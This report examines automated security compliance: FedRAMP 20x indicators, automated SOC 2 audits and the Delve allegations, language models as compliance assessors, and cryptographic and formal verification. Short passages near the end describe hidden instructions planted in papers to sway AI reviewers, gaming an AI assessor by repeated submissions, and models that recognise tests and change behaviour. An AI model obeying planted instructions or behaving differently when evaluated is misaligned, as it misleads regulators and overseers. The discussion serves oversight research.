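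Besides reviewing a file of true and false results, FedRAMP planned to hold technical discussions with each provider and its assessor, followed by tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined incident. In the first pilot, a provider could also report an indicator as "partial", but it had to correct partial and failing results within a year.

After the first pilot, FedRAMP said that the indicators could replace yearly written descriptions with nearly real-time evidence and improve security overall. The first claim is plausible, but the recaps give little support for the second because they do not compare breaches or hidden weaknesses under the old and new processes. They give better evidence of the difficulties. Some submissions in the first pilot were excellent and others were "terribly confusing". After the second, assessors still did not know how deeply to test or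 how much of a service to cover. A provider's own test can be weak, so if the assessment is superficial, a result of "true" could mean very little. FedRAMP's reviews went faster when the provider defined what would count as a failure and the assessor had read the test code.

Teuscher, who led several submissions to the first pilot, reports that they needed only one or two full-time engineers. The team used AI tools and adapted evidence from earlier audits, and some of the pilot's checks remained manual. Teuscher advises providers to aim for an accurate, continuous assessment rather than a perfect score. The account is useful evidence that a small team can do the work, but it comes from one participant and does not measure how often the tests were wrong.

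### From a login setting to a government decision

One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025), for example, required phishing-resistant two-factor login for all users, meaning methods that are hard to intercept or impersonate. FedRAMP later merged it into another indicator when it cut the total from 60 to 46, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026). Under the current version, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), a provider uses secure passwordless login "when feasible" and otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant two-factor login.

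Suppose a company applies for Class C certification. It designs its own tests, so the two in this table are only examples.

| Stage | What software does | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the tests | | Where passwordless login is feasible, and what counts as a failure |
| Testing every three days | Reads each account's login settings, and searches login records for anyone who got in with only a password | Whether the tests cover every account |
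| Handling a failure | Records the unprotected account | How much harm it could do to agencies, and how quickly to fix it |
| Updating the company's record | Adds daily results, going back up to a year | Whether the tests really demonstrate the indicator |
| Independent assessment, at least once a year | Supplies the test code and results | Whether the code works and the login protection is effective |
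| FedRAMP's review | Checks the format of the files | Whether to certify the service |
| An agency's decision | | Whether to use the service for its own data |

The company's Security Decision Record replaces the written security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires one version of this record for people and another for software. For each indicator, the company explains its measures and confirms that the automation is accurate. If the company breaks one of FedRAMP's other rules, it must explain the risk to customers, and a senior official must accept the reason.

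When the company applies, the package must show the service's status within the previous seven days and include an independent assessment from the previous three months. The daily results make it harder for the company to prepare only for a single inspection, but it still controls the tests and therefore much of the history.

Software can do nearly all the counting, but it cannot decide what "feasible" means. If the company classifies 200 accounts as exceptions and excludes them from the test, every result may be true while those accounts have weaker protection. Rerunning the program would give the same answer, so an assessor also has to question the exceptions.

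The company is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the whole package, even when an assessor or an outside tool supplied the information. It must also apply for certification itself. FedRAMP used to let assessors apply on a provider's behalf, but stopped because this confused people about who was responsible.

### The signed form for software suppliers

For software suppliers more generally, the government relied on signed statements. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to have suppliers state that they followed secure development practices. CISA published a common form for these statements in March 2024. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed it to confirm practices such as protecting the systems used to build software, tracking where components came from, and using automated tools to look for vulnerabilities.

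The form did not require supporting evidence, although a supplier could submit an independent assessment instead. Knowingly making a false statement to the government can be a crime, so the signer had a reason to be careful. But an agency that received two identical forms could not tell which signer had checked the facts. FedRAMP's tests provide much better evidence about the product, while the form identified one person who had vouched for it.

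The draft 20x indicators of April 2025 required providers to confirm that CISA had an attestation form for their outside software. A program could have returned "true" as soon as it found the form, without anyone testing the software. The current indicators on suppliers do not mention the form and instead require automatic monitoring of outside software for vulnerabilities.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to prepare rules requiring suppliers to send machine-readable attestations and supporting evidence for CISA to check. President Trump cancelled that plan in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement for the attestation form, which it considered burdensome and unproven. Agencies may still ask for the form when they think the risk justifies it.

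### Whether automated tests measure the right things

A common objection to automated compliance is that software checks whatever is easy to measure. Software can easily read a login setting, but no setting records whether a chief executive would delay a product launch to fix a security flaw. Yet one current indicator is that executive support for the provider's security goals "is persistently reviewed and demonstrated". A program could count the security meetings the executive attended, but then the company could improve its score by holding more meetings.

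FedRAMP has responded partly by looking for better evidence. In the first pilot, it accepted general statements about a provider's security staff and budget. It said that for Moderate services it would expect automated evidence that security staff took part in common operations. Records of staff reviewing software changes are more convincing than a headcount, since a company can employ security staff without consulting them. But these records don't show whether the company has enough staff or whether the reviews were any good.

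FedRAMP also keeps a role for expert judgment. Its guidance instructs assessors to use measurements where these answer the question, interview the provider's engineers, and test their explanations independently. FedRAMP adds that documents cannot prove that a security measure works. This is a fair criticism of the old process too, because a long written description can omit the hard questions as easily as a program can.

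The Consolidated Rules are less clear on this point. A Class C provider must have at least two automated methods for every indicator, apparently including executive support. Yet a provider may explain in its Security Decision Record that automation is unnecessary for a particular measure. If FedRAMP strictly enforces the two-method minimum, some providers will probably invent metrics that mean little. FedRAMP would learn more from a provider that admitted it had no good automated test and described what its assessor had examined instead.

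### Certifications by November 2026

FedRAMP opened Classes B and C to applicants on August 31, 2026, according to the assessment firm Schellman (2026). It will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). In October FedRAMP (2026) published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot.

The AI company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification in the autumn, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). By November 3, FedRAMP had also issued seven Class A certifications, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. No product had a full Class B or D certification, but 12 held pilot certifications at Class B and more than a dozen, including ChatGPT, held them at Class C. FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot products widely,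 but that it lacked the data to show this.

These totals make the new method look more established than it is. A Class A provider must address only seven indicators, and automated tests are optional. A provider qualifies for Class A mainly by having completed an assessment under another framework, such as a SOC 2 audit, in the past 12 months. So only one of the eight full certifications, Perplexity's, required automated tests for every indicator.

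## From 2018: automated SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report is an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, based on standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It can help a cloud service qualify for FedRAMP's entry class. Since about 2018, start-ups have sold software that automates much of the preparation for these reports. In March 2026, an anonymous former customer accused one of these start-ups, Delve, of also automating the auditor's conclusions, which Delve denies.

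### What the accountant signs

In a SOC 2 examination, a certified public accountant (CPA) tests a service company's controls over its customers' data. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy) that state law reserves this work for licensed CPAs. A SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. It can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly. Pawlicki stresses that the report is not a certification, because two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had very different controls tested.

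A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For the company with the nightly check on two-factor login, a Type I report could be based on the settings for March 31. A Type II report would need evidence from the whole period, including whether an account created in February had two-factor login from the start.

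In a SOC 2 report, the company's managers sign a statement that their description of the system is accurate, and a CPA signs an opinion. The report then lists each control, the test the CPA performed and the result.

SOC 2 is voluntary, but customers often insist on it because they cannot inspect every supplier's systems. A report can determine who wins a contract, according to Inc. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that buyers tend to stop asking questions once they receive one.

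### What the platforms automate

Companies used to prepare for an examination by collecting dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Vanta, founded in 2018, was an early seller of software that connects to a company's cloud accounts and collects the settings automatically. These platforms also supply model policies, assign tasks to staff and help draft the description of the system. They can improve the evidence, because an auditor who reads settings directly from the client's systems doesn't have to rely on the screenshots an employee chose to send. The accounting firm AAFCPAs calls this software a "coordination engine, not a compliance engine" in *Understanding SOC Automation* (2026).

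The auditor's work begins with deciding what to test. An auditor who receives three months of "compliant" results from the nightly check still has to test the program that produced them, as with any automated control, and record the results. The platform can supply the log, but if it also writes the auditor's finding, it is doing the auditor's job.

Commercial arrangements make this line harder to maintain. *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools* (Pierce, 2022) reports that some vendors were already selling "bundled audits", in which an affiliated firm did the examination at a low price. The AICPA's ethics guidance, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, identifies threats to independence in such deals when a platform sets the audit fee, imposes the deadline or provides a large share of the auditor's clients. An auditor who depends on one platform for work has an incentive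 not to find fault with the evidence the platform collects.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to make companies compliant in days. In December 2025, several hundred customers received an anonymous email claiming that a publicly accessible spreadsheet contained links to their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. The chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had exposed links to draft reports and that the audits were valid.

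Detailed accusations followed on March 19, 2026, when DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company's software wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had supplied its information, and that audit firms then signed without checking. The post also described forms pre-filled with board minutes, security exercises and risk assessments, which a customer could adopt with a click although none of the events had taken place. According to the post, when DeepDelver's employer forgot to enrol some staff before the audit period began, Delve marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete anyway.

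According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked a company for $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually accepted $6,000, including an audit under the international security standard ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (in which hired experts try to break in). Even at $30 an hour, the penetration test would use up the full $6,000 and leave nothing for either audit. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan.

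### What the leaked reports can show

DeepDelver and people at other Delve customers analysed 575 leaked files. They counted 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II. When they searched the text for distinctive sentences, they found a clumsy one about "an Endpoint Security Solution" in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports and another with a grammatical mistake in 492.

The search showed only that the 493 reports shared a sentence, although Corporate Compliance Insights describes them as "nearly identical". Those sentences came from the description of the company's system, where shared wording is least surprising, because many small software firms rent the same cloud services and could use the same paragraph about them.

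The test results are much harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports contained the same statements that the auditor could not test certain controls because the company had not suffered a security incident, made a significant change to key roles or lost a customer. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during its audit period, which is generous, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000.

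But most of these files were drafts, and the calculation shows only that the statements were default text, not that an auditor signed them. Other details point to a template. Someone had typed "sdf" and "g" into the spreadsheet as test values, and the same letters appeared in the corresponding reports. Some files already contained the auditor's opinion and test results but still lacked the customer's description and signature. If the files are genuine, this is strong evidence that software inserted the conclusions before the customer had finished its part.

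It matters more whether auditors later replaced the default text. DeepDelver compared drafts with published reports, showed two examples, and said that the final report for one company, Ziina, differed from the draft only in having the auditor's digital signature. An unchanged report does not quite prove that nobody did the tests, because an auditor could have done them and found the prewritten results correct, but that is hard to believe of hundreds of companies. To prove that the tests were not done for any one company, an investigator would need the auditor's working papers or a contradicting fact, such as a customer who left during a period when the signed report recorded no departures.

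### Delve's explanation

Delve's main answer is that it is not the auditor. According to TechInformed, Delve said on March 20 that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduces. Delve also denied supplying fabricated evidence and described the material as standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026).

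In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik added that every compliance platform uses policy templates. He accused DeepDelver of singling out one manual integration while ignoring more than 600 automated tests, and of dismissing Delve's AI while admitting that it had answered 70% of a security questionnaire. He also believes that an attacker bought the product under false pretences, stole internal data and used it in a smear campaign.

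The template explanation is reasonable for policies, since two companies can adopt the same password policy if both follow it. It could also cover template meeting minutes, if the customer holds the meeting and corrects the text. Much therefore depends on the customer. DeepDelver admits that the author's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. That company's managers would bear some responsibility for anything false they signed, whatever Delve had told them.

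The explanation works less well for test results, which depend on evidence that nobody has when writing a template. Kaushik's list of templates covers policies, board meetings and risk assessments but not auditors' conclusions. The alleged theft may be a crime, but it has little bearing on whether the files are genuine, and Kaushik refers to the spreadsheet as Delve's own.

Kaushik apologised to customers for falling short of the company's standards as it grew. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". These steps would make sense if the accusations were true, but also if Delve only wanted to reassure worried customers.

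### Customers, investors and a lawsuit

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, according to Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described the break as "parting ways" (The Tech (2026)).

Some customers left too. Context AI told TechCrunch that it had moved to Vanta after the March reports (*Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*). LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, announced on March 30 that it would redo its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work with Vanta and independent auditors. It has since published *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

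On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software, which were available for about 40 minutes. The recruiting firm Mercor, which used LiteLLM, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Several class actions against Mercor followed. One, filed in federal court in Texas, also names LiteLLM's parent company and Delve. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that the amended complaint of April 5 accuses Delve of fabricating at least 494 compliance reports. The leaked files included test documents and unfinished drafts, so 494 is not a count of reports that auditors issued.

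The plaintiffs also face a causation problem. Mercor was not a Delve customer, so they would probably have to connect Delve's work for LiteLLM to Mercor's decision to use LiteLLM, and then to the theft. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner in its release process, and said release credentials stored there had made the damage worse. A careful auditor might have questioned how LiteLLM stored those credentials, but SOC 2 auditors test samples of controls and would not necessarily have checked this. The listed defendants do not include an audit firm, although auditors sign SOC 2 opinions.

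The allegations in that complaint remain unproven. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no confirmed report of a criminal charge or an official investigation into Delve.

### The accountants' response

The AICPA had been worried about these platforms for years. On February 1, 2026, seven weeks before the accusations, its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, published *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. In the article, Terry O'Brien, a member of the institute's SOC 2 working group, said that any five reports from some high-volume providers were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". After the accusations, the AICPA issued more guidance, including *FAQs* (2026) on software tools, dated March 31, and *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) on deals with the tools' vendors, dated April 13.

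The institute's main means of enforcement is peer review, in which an outside accountant inspects a firm's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert sent in May, which warned these reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm seems risky, for example because it finishes examinations implausibly fast, the reviewer should compare several files, often about five. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or submit to further checks. From June 1, the institute's staff also planned to contact the people leading reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

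This is much the same method that DeepDelver used, and it should work well against a firm that copies most of its reports. If a hypothetical firm made half its reports from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two of them 81% of the time. If it made only a tenth that way, the chance would fall to 8%. The reviewers' alerts are also advisory, since the Peer Review Board has not approved their contents (AICPA, *Reviewer alert*, 2025). And peer review does not cover a firm that has never enrolled, or a signer who only pretends to be a CPA. Pawlicki says such people break state law when they sign fraudulent reports, but a state authority would have to pursue them.

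Comparing the wording of reports will also become less useful. A language model could word the same untested conclusion differently in each one, which would remove the repeated grammatical mistakes that exposed the shared template. The reviewer would then have to ask for the evidence behind a result, such as the list of accounts the auditor examined.

### Whether the audits were already superficial

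Some accountants think Delve is a symptom of an older problem. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the profession had already turned SOC 2 into "a checkbox exercise". The incentives support this view. The company pays for the report and wants a clean one quickly, while many buyers want only to know that it exists. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never opened the report. Under a fixed fee, every extra hour of testing also reduces the auditor's profit.

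Pawlicki replies that most SOC 2 work is sound. Neither side offers a measurement, such as how often a second auditor finds failures that the first one missed. The critics of cheap reports whom the Journal of Accountancy quotes work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, but they could still be right about the templates.

Even if many older audits were shallow, they differ from what DeepDelver alleges. An auditor who tests 25 accounts for a fixed fee has some evidence, and a customer's lawyer can later ask which accounts they were. If software wrote the result and the auditor merely signed it, there is no testing or review to ask about, as with the robo-signed mortgage affidavits. Dishonest auditors could always invent results by hand, but they had to do it again for each client, whereas a template lets them produce another false report with almost no work.

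Even if true, the allegations are a weak argument against automated evidence, because DeepDelver complained that Delve automated too little of it. Many of the "integrations", DeepDelver said, were forms for uploading screenshots, and the product contained hardly any AI. On this account, the reports lacked an independent person who examined the evidence and was free to reach a different conclusion.

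## From 2023: AI systems that assess other systems

An AI system can also do the examination itself by reading a company's evidence, applying the rule and writing the conclusion. In 2023 researchers began using large language models to grade other models' output on a large scale, because human graders were slow and expensive. Compliance assessments are slow and expensive too. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess each system before selling it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that one assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500.

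### Agreement with legal experts

AIReg-Bench tests whether language models judge compliance with the AI Act as lawyers do. Companies publish almost none of their real documentation, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to invent AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including exam proctoring and credit scoring. The model then wrote 120 excerpts from the technical documents a company might give its assessor. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, such as the one on human oversight, and the researchers steered two thirds of the excerpts towards a violation.

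Three legal experts, from a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers, scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Much of the disagreement came from one strict and one lenient expert, and alpha rose to 0.786 without them. In the worst case, three experts gave the same account of risk management for a credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5.

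Ten language models scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model with the median expert. They used Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement, weighted so that larger differences counted more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the median expert, with a kappa of 0.863, and came within one point on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini agreed least, at 0.624. It was more generous than the median expert on 54% of excerpts and stricter on 2%. When the researchers told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be "harsh" and "critical", its bias shrank but its agreement with the experts got worse.

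This does not show that Gemini was better than a lawyer. A median of three scores reduces the effect of any one expert's quirks, so a model can agree with the median more closely than the experts agree with one another. A one-point difference can also decide the outcome if the regulator draws the line between 3 and 4. And the models were given only documents, so the study could not measure how often they would miss a violation that a company had left out of its documents.

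### Newer models and harder rules

All ten of those models are now out of date. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested later ones on rules with exceptions, and the results depended heavily on how the rule was structured. Every leading model it tested got all 43 scenarios right on an English-language rule that people could satisfy in several ways. On rules about spacecraft with a three-level chain of exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5-mini 75%. Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected one 59-year-old veteran on every run.

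In the main tests, the models erred by rejecting people who qualified. But in a later set of deliberately difficult cases, configurations of three models, including the newer Opus 4.7, approved someone who did not qualify. New York's rule on two-factor login has a similar chain of conditions, because it allows approved substitutes and requires them to be reviewed yearly. An assessor that did not check for the review would pass an account it should fail.

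Opus 4.6's score on the spacecraft rules also rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. Even this improvement would have made a company's March test results out of date.

Several studies suggest that models are better at reading evidence than at applying a rule to it. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested a team of AI agents on IT-Grundschutz, the German government's security standard. The agents were very good at finding the components of a company's computer systems in its documents, but not accurate enough at checking them against the standard's requirements. The study recommends using AI as an "intelligent pre-processor" for a human auditor.

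Another option is to let ordinary software apply the rule. Suppose a company must switch on two-factor login before anyone uses a new account. An assessor has to find both events in a long log and check their order. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that language models are limited as judges of such rules but highly effective at labelling what happened at each step. A conventional program can then apply the rule exactly to those labels. This seems sensible, because people can test the program like any other automated control and check a sample of the labels for errors.

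Automated assessment will not settle disputes about what a rule covers. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), an AI wrote a login service, and a checker marked it on 14 items based on SOC 2. One item concerned security settings for cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, but the service did not use cookies. The same code scored 89% if that item counted as a failure and 96% if it counted as a pass.

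High agreement with a human expert can also rest on very few cases. *EADC* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with human scores on 36 answers to compliance questions, found a correlation of 0.82, and concluded that the judge was a reliable substitute. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.66 to 0.90.

In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the EU AI Act to three general assistants and five built for regulatory work. They found that specialist development did not by itself ensure better answers. Companies can already use online checkers to see how the Act applies to them, but *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined these tools.

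### How many certificates would be wrong

A regulator needs to know how many of an assessor's certificates are false, which a single accuracy figure does not show. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 systems, of which 50 break the rules, and passes 90% of the compliant ones. The table compares an assessor that catches 95% of the violations with one that catches half.

| | Catches 95% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
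| Non-compliant systems that pass | 2.5 | 25 |
| Compliant systems that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Share of certificates that are wrong | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Compliant systems that fail | 95 | 95 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.3% | 88.0% |

The second assessor misses ten times as many violations as the first, yet its overall accuracy is only about two percentage points lower. More than 97% of its certificates are correct, but 95% would be correct even if it approved every system, because most of the systems were compliant.

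The result gets much worse if violations are common. If 300 of the 1,000 systems broke the rules, 19% of the weaker assessor's certificates would be wrong, compared with 2.3% of the stronger one's. A company that sells an AI assessor should therefore report how many violations it catches separately from how many compliant systems it passes, and a buyer needs to know roughly how common violations are.

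### Errors that the score hides

The catch rate comes from test cases, and an assessor can do far worse on real systems. Suppose a company uses the same language model to write its login software and to assess it. If the model left out contractors' accounts when it wrote the software, it may well leave them out again when it checks. A benchmark would not reveal this because somebody else planted its violations, and the model might catch 95% of those but hardly any of its own.

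Using a different developer's model should help, though models that learned from much of the same text may still share some mistakes. AIReg-Bench offers a little evidence on this, since an OpenAI model wrote all its documents. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3 mini, assessed the documents too generously, but two others, GPT-5 and o3, were slightly stricter than the experts. xAI's Grok 3 mini was about as generous as GPT-4o. Leniency had no obvious link to the developer, although the study was not designed to test for one.

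The company under assessment usually writes the documents and wants to pass. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good result. The crudest way is to hide an instruction to the AI in the text. In 2025 some academics did this in their research papers, asking AI reviewers for a positive review in text that human readers would not notice.

A company could also keep resubmitting its documents until the assessor passes them. If an assessor wrongly passes a non-compliant system 5% of the time, and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next, a company that submits ten versions has about a 40% chance of at least one pass. It could then file that version and delete the others. A regulator can make this harder by logging every submission, or by having the assessor test the product. For example, the assessor could check whether a password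 alone opens an account, which doesn't depend on what the company writes.

But an AI system under test may recognise the test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's engine software did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a leading new model very often considered that it might be in a test.

Recognising a test matters less if the system behaves the same way regardless, and developers have so far done a poor job of measuring whether it does. Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers. An AI judge scored the audit transcripts and found signs in 43% of them that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026),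 a post that reports these figures, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, because a regulator can't adjust a test result without knowing the size or direction of the effect.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

A regulator that doubts an assessor may be unable to repeat the whole test, because the developer may refuse to hand over its model and the assessor may want to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Some newer methods let an outsider check part of the work without seeing the model or the questions.

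One method relies on secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a typical design, the hardware computes hashes of the model and the test it has loaded, then signs the hashes and the score with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with published ones to confirm that a particular test ran on a particular model and produced a particular score.

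The user needs suitable chips and usually accepts a modest loss of speed. Everyone also has to trust the chip manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. In 2024, researchers bypassed the protection on one manufacturer's processors with an attack called BadRAM, which needed about $10 of equipment and access to the machine. This is a problem for audits because a developer that runs the test on its own computers has that access.

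A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. It relies on mathematics rather than trust in the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve for producing such proofs. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one model. It can then supply a proof with each response to show that this model produced the response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

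These proofs would also help a company detect whether a vendor had quietly replaced its AI assessor. A company that validated the assessor in March could demand proof that the same model wrote the November report. The main drawback is that creating a proof takes far more computation than generating the response, though checking one is quick. In 2024 an academic system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

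As with a digital seal, a valid proof or hardware signature does not make the content correct.

A machine-checked proof can establish properties of the assessed software itself. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by running them on many random inputs, which can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements and proved that the compiled test programs would finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. The work covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

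Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote proofs totaling 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a kernel checks every step. A regulator could therefore accept such a proof without trusting Claude, as long as it trusted the kernel and understood what the proof was about.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that proofs like these used to take years of expert work. This project took a few weeks, and Claude also found and patched bugs during it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the number of bugs in the hundreds and adds that the proofs do not cover problems caused by faulty hardware or by several parts of a program running at once.

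| Method | What it shows | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report from secure hardware | A given test ran on a given model and produced this score | Suitable chips, and trust in their maker | Whether the test measures what the law requires |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A given model produced this response | Heavy computation for each proof | Whether the response is right |
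| Machine-checked proof of software | A program has a stated property for every input within set limits | Stating the right property, then weeks of AI work | Whether the property amounts to compliance |

### From a proved property to the law

A developer might prove that its login program never opens an account until it has verified two factors. This would be much stronger evidence than a sample of 300 accounts, because it would apply to every account that uses the program. But someone has to define "factor" first. If the definition allowed two passwords, the proof would be valid but the company would still break New York's rule. The proof also would not cover an old email server that lets people in without using the program.

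In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that AI has made proofs easy enough to produce that the main difficulty is deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Anthropic's project illustrates their point well. Claude also wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of Python, and proved that it matched a formal account of how Python behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, so roughly 850 programs behaved differently. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed them, because it compared the interpreter only with the formal account.

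Researchers can check a formal version of Python by running Python itself and counting the differences, but nobody can run the AI Act's human oversight requirement on a million examples to check a formal version of it. The nearest equivalent is to ask lawyers, and the experts in AIReg-Bench gave the same excerpt scores of both 1 and 5.

Legislators can narrow this gap by creating legal presumptions. Under the AI Act, a system that meets certain official technical standards is presumed to conform to the Act. If such a standard named a test and a pass mark, a signed hardware report could show nearly everything the presumption required. This would work best for something measurable, such as an error rate, and much less well for human oversight.

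### The case for automated compliance

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will plausibly be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Legislators now have to choose between regulating AI early, which may stifle useful innovation, and waiting, which may allow harm. If compliance becomes cheap, regulating for safety will sacrifice less innovation. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest that legislatures pass some rules now that take effect only once AI tools can reliably do the compliance work.

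Cheaper compliance would particularly help start-ups, which can't spread the cost of a legal department over thousands of customers. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) also expects AI to eliminate most of the cost of compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) calls automation inevitable because AI systems are becoming too complex and change too quickly for people to keep assessing them by hand.

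Automation might make compliance reporting more accurate as well as cheaper. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* points out that companies commonly send regulators inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies lack the staff to pursue them. Software that reads a company's systems every few days would correct much of the outdated data, as FedRAMP's tests are meant to. It would be less effective against data that a company falsifies before the software reads it.

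The weakness of a rule that takes effect only once good tools exist is that somebody has to decide when the tools are reliable. The companies subject to the rule would gain by arguing that the tools are unreliable, and would often control the documents needed to check. A danger may also arrive before the tools do. The proposal therefore suits reporting duties, where a two-year delay does limited harm, much better than it suits precautions against a catastrophe. It acknowledges that nobody knows when automated compliance will arrive, and that difficult trade-offs remain until then.

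*can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI will also help more people find loopholes, because it gives them cheap access to the kind of advice that once took an expensive lawyer. Legislators close loopholes slowly, and the essay predicts that they will fall further behind. An automated assessor could make this worse if it applied a rule literally and certified every system that met the rule's wording but defeated its purpose.

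Documents that take little effort to produce are also weaker evidence. A careful risk assessment used to show that somebody had spent several days thinking about the risks. If a model can write an equally convincing one in a minute, the document shows only that the company requested it. This objection is much weaker when the tool tests the product, which gives regulators a good reason to automate product tests before they automate the reading of documents.

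The savings could also pay for people to check the AI. At €7,500 each, human assessments of all 1,000 systems in the earlier example would cost €7.5 million. If people reassessed only the systems that the AI rejected, the cost would be about €1 million, and most of the 95 compliant companies that it had wrongly failed would get their certificates. But this would not catch any false certificates. For another €750,000, the regulator could have people reassess 100 randomly chosen systems that had passed. If the AI was catching only half of all violations, there would be about a 95% chance that the sample included at least one system whose violation it had missed.

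## Who answers for an attestation made by an AI agent

The law does not treat software as a person, so an AI agent that wrongly passes a system cannot pay a fine, lose a licence or go to prison. A person or company has to answer for what the agent states, and existing rules usually make clear who that is. Punishing them is harder, because many penalties apply only to someone who knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, and an officer who trusted the agent may have done neither.

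### Whose statement it is

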